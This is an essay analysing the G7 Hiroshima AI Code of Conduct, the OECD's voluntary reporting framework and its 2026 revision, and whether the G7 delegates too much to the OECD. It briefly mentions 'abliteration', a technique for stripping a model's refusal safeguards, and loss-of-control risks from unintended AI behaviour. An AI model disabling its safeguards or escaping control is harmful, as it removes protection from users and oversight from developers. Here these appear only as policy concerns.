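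It is harder to say whether the framework made AI safer. In its press release on the 2025 analysis, the OECD (2025) wrote that many organisations were developing "increasingly sophisticated methods" to evaluate and reduce risks. The reports may well describe sophisticated methods, but a single round of reports cannot show that methods are becoming more sophisticated or that the G7's Code is the cause. Frank Hersey of the regulatory news service MLex noted in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (2025) that the companies emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. Binding law could explain many of the practices they reported to the OECD.

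The framework has also had a limited effect among potential readers. At their summit in June 2025 the G7 leaders promised to raise awareness of it, but about half of the respondents to the later Brookings survey knew of it without knowing it in detail. Even among the 17 members of the original task force, which helped to design the framework, fewer than half had reported by late November 2025. Some of them, such as the French testing laboratory LNE, may have had little to report. That would not explain the absence of Meta and Mistral AI, which both develop large models and had not reported by the end of November 2026.

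### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a revised framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, alongside the G7 ministers' meeting. It had tested the new form with organisations from seven countries. Companies helped to prepare it, as they had with version 1. Microsoft said it had contributed to an informal OECD-led task force, according to IT Brief Australia.

The new version keeps the seven themes but addresses several of the complaints. It separates model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. Several questions now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation, so readers can count the organisations that report a practice and see how each applies it. New questions cover AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, often by using other software. The OECD still does not verify the answers, but it has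 simplified the form for small firms and linked it to its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI.

The more structured format of version 2.0 does not seem to have deterred organisations from reporting. Organisations submitted 31 reports under it between June and September, compared with 25 in the whole of 2025. Recruitment may explain much of the increase, however, since the OECD announced at the launch that more than 50 organisations had pledged to report.

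Only around 20 of the roughly 55 organisations on the pledge list published by the OECD (2026) had reported by the end of November. Amazon, SoftBank and Mistral AI were among those that had not. The rest of the 31 reports came from organisations that were not on the list, such as Anthropic and NTT, so comparing the total with the number of pledges overstates the response. The OECD plans a fuller analysis using reports submitted by 15 January 2027, so organisations that have pledged still have time to report.

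The OECD has begun to publish early results, starting with the articles *Inside AI risk management* on 23 November 2026 and *Governing agentic AI* on 1 December. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents, ranging from a handful of internal research tools to features across thousands of product releases. Twenty of the 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents. Only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use and the data it can reach, rather than the model alone. These figures rely on the organisations' own accounts, but they give governments a rough count of how many report a given safeguard, which would have been hard to get from the free-form answers of 2025.

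## The case that the G7 hands over too much

Nobody has to act on what the Hiroshima reports reveal, such as how few organisations describe assessing a whole agent system for risks. The OECD publishes the answers but cannot set requirements for companies. The G7 governments could set requirements at home, but they share only a voluntary code. The G7 may have handed the OECD work that governments should do themselves.

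### Accountability

Delegation may make it too easy for ministers to announce progress. Every year they can welcome an OECD paper or a new version of the questionnaire without binding companies or themselves to anything. This objection is an inference from the wording of the ministers' declarations and from criticism of a similar agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched in November 2026. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacked teeth. CeSIA was not talking about the OECD, but the same complaint fits the Hiroshima Code of Conduct.

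The G7 ministers' declaration of 29 May 2026 gives the objection some support. In it, the ministers commended the revised reporting framework and cited "significantly broader private sector engagement". The OECD had launched the revised version only the day before, and no organisation had yet reported under it. The ministers could point only to the first round of reports and to pledges, most of them still unfulfilled six months later. The number of reports did rise over the summer, but only after the ministers had taken credit for broader engagement.

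Delegation also makes it harder to tell who is responsible. The OECD, companies and a G7 working group all contributed to the first questionnaire, which was weaker than the Code on severe dangers. A member of parliament who wanted to know why would have had trouble finding anyone to answer for it.

Defenders can reply that the G7 sets the mandate and approves the texts, and that ministers do not need the OECD to avoid binding commitments. Much of the Paris package came from outside the OECD and is just as voluntary. Inria, the French research institute for digital science, led a policy paper on AI agents. The French presidency prepared an overview of ways to save energy and other resources in the digital sector, and the ministers supported a common set of principles for protecting minors online. Finance officials have been no stricter. The G7's Cyber Expert Group, in a statement on AI published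 by HM Treasury (2025), "encourages jurisdictions to monitor ongoing developments".

This is a good answer to the claim that delegation causes the lack of binding decisions. The G7 has no formal powers, and its members disagree about regulation, so it would probably produce voluntary texts with or without the OECD. It is a weaker answer on responsibility, because the G7 can approve a text without checking every question in it.

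#### The paper on AI openness

The OECD's 2026 discussion paper on AI openness is a useful test of who is in control. Openness here means how much of an AI system, such as the model weights, code or training data, its developer releases for others to use and modify. It lets researchers and small firms build on models they could not afford to train. It also lets people remove a model's safeguards, and a developer cannot recall weights once users have downloaded them.

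The title *The Benefits of AI Openness* covers only one side of the subject. Such a paper from a respected international organisation would be very convenient for a government that wanted to promote open models without dwelling on the dangers. The ministers cited it as support for the benefits of openness in science, innovation and economic growth. They call it an "OECD G7 Discussion paper", which suggests that the two bodies agreed on the subject, but the declaration does not record who proposed it or who set its scope. If the French presidency asked for a paper on benefits, the ministers were in charge and should answer for the choice, but if the Secretariat narrowed the subject itself, it had more influence on policy than the word "adviser" implies.

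The ministers' response to the paper points towards the first explanation. They adopted their own document, the "Vision" on openness. Digital Policy Alert's *G7 digital and technology ministers adopted vision document on AI openness* (2026) lists governments, AI providers, researchers and civil society as the Vision's intended readers. The Vision is meant to provide a common vocabulary for different degrees of openness. In the declaration, the ministers mentioned "the management of possible risks", but mainly because a lack of clarity there could "undermine trust and weaken AI adoption". Their emphasis was therefore much the same as the paper's.

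Some of the same governments were more direct in November. The signatories of the Paris Call acknowledged the risk of people removing safeguards, including through "abliteration", a technique that disables a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. They also wanted to preserve the benefits of open-weight development. They included Mistral AI and Hugging Face, which both have a commercial interest in open models. Governments could evidently discuss the risk when they wanted to, so the openness paper is better evidence of the ministers' priorities in May than of the OECD's power over them.

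### Legitimacy

Seven rich countries and the European Union agreed the Code of Conduct, and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, runs the scheme based on it. Yet the G7 offers both to the rest of the world. The objection that this is unfair to everyone else is also an inference, based on the membership figures and on who attends which meeting.

The Friends Group, launched in 2024, had grown to 69 countries and the European Union by August 2026, according to the list that 春夏冬 cites from Japan's communications ministry. That is only about a third of the members of the United Nations. A separate "Partners' Community" of companies and other organisations that support the group's work had 52 members in October 2026.

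Friends did not negotiate the Code, and joining the group does not give them a vote in the OECD. Some have a say as members of the Global Partnership on AI, through which the ministers say the OECD supports the framework. But the partnership had only 44 member countries in July 2024, so at least 25 of the 69 Friends did not belong to it.

Reporting is also open only to organisations in eligible countries. A developer elsewhere can follow the Code but cannot publish its answers alongside those of Microsoft or OpenAI. This could put it at a disadvantage if it wants to show foreign customers that it manages risks properly.

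France invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and Korea to the ministers' online meeting on 20 October 2026, but only for the item on protecting young people online. The G7 members and the OECD discussed the security of advanced AI without them. Korea belongs to the OECD, and Brazil and India belong to the Global Partnership, so having a seat in the OECD's own AI bodies was not enough to join that discussion.

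The best reply is that the OECD makes the G7's work less exclusive, since seven governments and the EU would otherwise run the scheme alone. A small group may also have good reasons to discuss security in private. And the expansion reaches beyond rich allies. In May the ministers welcomed new Friends from developing countries and an action plan that the group had announced in March.

But a larger Friends Group does not necessarily produce more reports. 春夏冬 makes this point about Japan, where government support for the process is strongest. Seven Japanese organisations reported in April 2025, and seven had reported under version 2.0 by October 2026. If the Japanese government's support has not raised the number of Japanese participants, a declaration of support from a country with few AI developers is unlikely to add many reports.

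The obvious alternative is the United Nations, where every country has a seat. Governments do not seem to regard it as a rival to the OECD. In a joint statement published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, the leaders of Japan and France welcomed the UN's first dialogue on AI governance and agreed to work together in the G7, the G20, the OECD, the Global Partnership and the UN. This is only modest evidence, because diplomatic statements often list every available forum. But Japan and France have put more effort than most countries into the Hiroshima process and the Global Partnership, and had the most reason to protect both from competition.

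The G20 is another way to reach more countries. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to take international AI standards there in 2027. The G20 AI Principles of 2019 already brought in China and India without requiring them to join anything. That approach worked for short, general principles, but it might be harder to repeat with a questionnaire in which companies report how they protect their model weights.

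The legitimacy objection is more serious if the G7 wants the Code to be a global standard, because that would need approval from many governments that had no part in writing it. If the G7 wants a common standard for companies based mostly in its member countries, its membership is roughly right.

### Fitness for security work

The OECD is an economic organisation that works through committees, consensus and published reports. Responding to a dangerous new AI model requires secure channels, technical staff and quick decisions. The OECD may therefore be the wrong body to handle the security of the most advanced models, known as frontier models.

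Among the G7 ministers, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, comes closest to holding this view. He reportedly spoke to G7 counterparts on 22 September about establishing an international organisation for AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). This suggests that he saw a gap that the existing bodies did not fill, though he was not necessarily criticising the OECD.

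The tasks that the G7 assigned in 2026 show the limits of its reliance on the OECD for work on AI. At their Evian summit in June, the leaders gave the most urgent work to people outside the OECD. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts were to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets. MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026) adds that finance ministers and central bank governors would examine AI in the financial sector. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) had just finished guidance, which Germany and Italy negotiated, on "software bills of materials" for AI, lists of a system's components that help users find weaknesses quickly.

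| Who does the work | Task | Where the G7 set it out |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Supporting the reporting framework | Ministers' declaration, May 2026 |
| OECD with G7 members | A tool for small firms to assess their readiness for AI | Ministers' declaration, May 2026 |
| OECD, members of the network of AI evaluation institutes and others | Discussions on making risk assessments comparable | Ministers' declaration, May 2026 |
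| Finance ministers and central bank governors | Opportunities and risks of AI in finance | Leaders' statement, June 2026 |
| National cybersecurity agencies | Component lists for AI systems; guidance on encryption that can withstand quantum computers | Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026 |

A week before the summit, President Trump had told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models on national security grounds, so the leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries or companies access. No international organisation could have settled this question, because access depended on the American government and a few American companies.

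On this evidence, the G7 has not handed the OECD its security work, but the objection does apply to one part of it. In the secure AI section of their May declaration, the ministers warned about malicious cyber activities and help with chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. The main instrument for developers that they named there was the OECD's reporting framework, which they called "a key multi-stakeholder platform". A voluntary questionnaire can show a government whether a company has a process for such risks, but not whether a particular model is dangerous. A yearly report will also usually come too late to help in an emergency.

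#### The October statement

The ministers discussed frontier models again on 20 October. The French chair issued a statement afterwards, which 春夏冬 describes from the Japanese government's provisional translation. A chair's statement carries less weight than a declaration adopted by all the ministers, but this one is a fairly detailed account of their discussion.

The chair distinguished between risks from the systems themselves, such as cybersecurity flaws and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, and risks from misuse, such as cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological or radiological capabilities. Ministers discussed measures that developers could take at every stage, including before they release a model. The chair also called for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents.

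The chair proposed that this work draw on existing bodies, including the OECD, the evaluation network and the standards organisations, with developers and independent experts taking part voluntarily. The OECD was one contributor among several, with no suggestion that it should coordinate the others.

The chair's main idea for better coordination was a high-level group inside the G7. Four G7 groups already deal with parts of the subject:

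- the digital and technology working group;
- the Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of national agencies;
- the Cyber Expert Group, which belongs to the finance track and includes finance ministries and central banks;
- the Ise-Shima Cyber Group, which belongs to the foreign ministers' track.

A high-level group could connect the G7's own security groups when something serious happens quickly. The chair presented it only as one option, and the ministers did not set it up in October. The proposal suggests that the G7's problem with security is more that it has spread the work over too many of its own groups than that it has delegated too much.

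Three weeks later, on 9 November, Macron brought together governments, companies and researchers for the Paris Call, which was not a G7 decision. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six signatory countries, of which only Canada and France are in the G7. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone, probably because the list was still open. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

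The signatories mention the Hiroshima process as earlier groundwork and want the evaluation network to help make test results comparable, but they do not mention the OECD. Some of their promises also go further than anything in the reporting framework. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, developers committed to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, and policy makers promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. All this is voluntary too, and Stanciuc notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. Still, these governments did not turn to the OECD to collect the test results and incident warnings they wanted.

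### Where the disagreement lies

People who disagree about the OECD's role often mean different things by "deciding". The G7 formally decides, because it adopts the codes and declarations, but the OECD chooses much of the wording of the questions and can remove an organisation from the list of participants. People who think these details matter little will see an efficient division of labour, while those who think they determine whether the Code has any effect will want ministers to supervise them more closely. It would help to know how often the G7 has sent back or substantially changed an OECD draft, but the declarations record only what ministers finally approved.

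The three studies of the first round could not settle whether voluntary reports change what companies do. If they do, the G7 has gained something useful with little effort, even without binding rules, but if they don't, the framework may do harm by making it look as if governments have dealt with the problem. The second version makes a better test possible. The OECD could check whether the organisations that did not describe assessing their whole agent systems do so in their next reports, and then ask them why. It would still have to separate the effect of reporting from that of laws such as the EU's AI Act.

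The disagreement about inclusion is largely about whether to compare the OECD with the G7, which is smaller, or with the UN, which is much larger. People who want rules quickly from the governments with the most influence over leading companies will accept a narrow group, but people who think the countries affected by AI should help write the rules will not, even if many countries join the Friends Group afterwards.

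Finally, it is unclear how much the arrangement depends on who holds the presidency. The United States takes over in 2027, and in May the ministers, including the American representative, said they looked forward to "continued cooperation". The reporting framework should survive the change because it has already passed from Italy to Canada to France, and the OECD can keep it open without new instructions each January. The first Trump administration also supported housing the Global Partnership's secretariat at the OECD, so the American position on the organisation is not simply hostile.

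Participation is more vulnerable because it has depended heavily on individual governments promoting the framework. An American presidency could bring in Meta and perhaps other developers that have stayed away if it promoted the framework, but if it didn't, the OECD would be running a scheme with little political support in the country where many of the most advanced models are built. The high-level group on frontier models is even less secure, because it was only an option under the French presidency and the next presidency would have to take it up. The American presidency will have an early chance to show whether it intends to use the results of the reporting when the OECD produces its fuller analysis of the version 2.0 reports.
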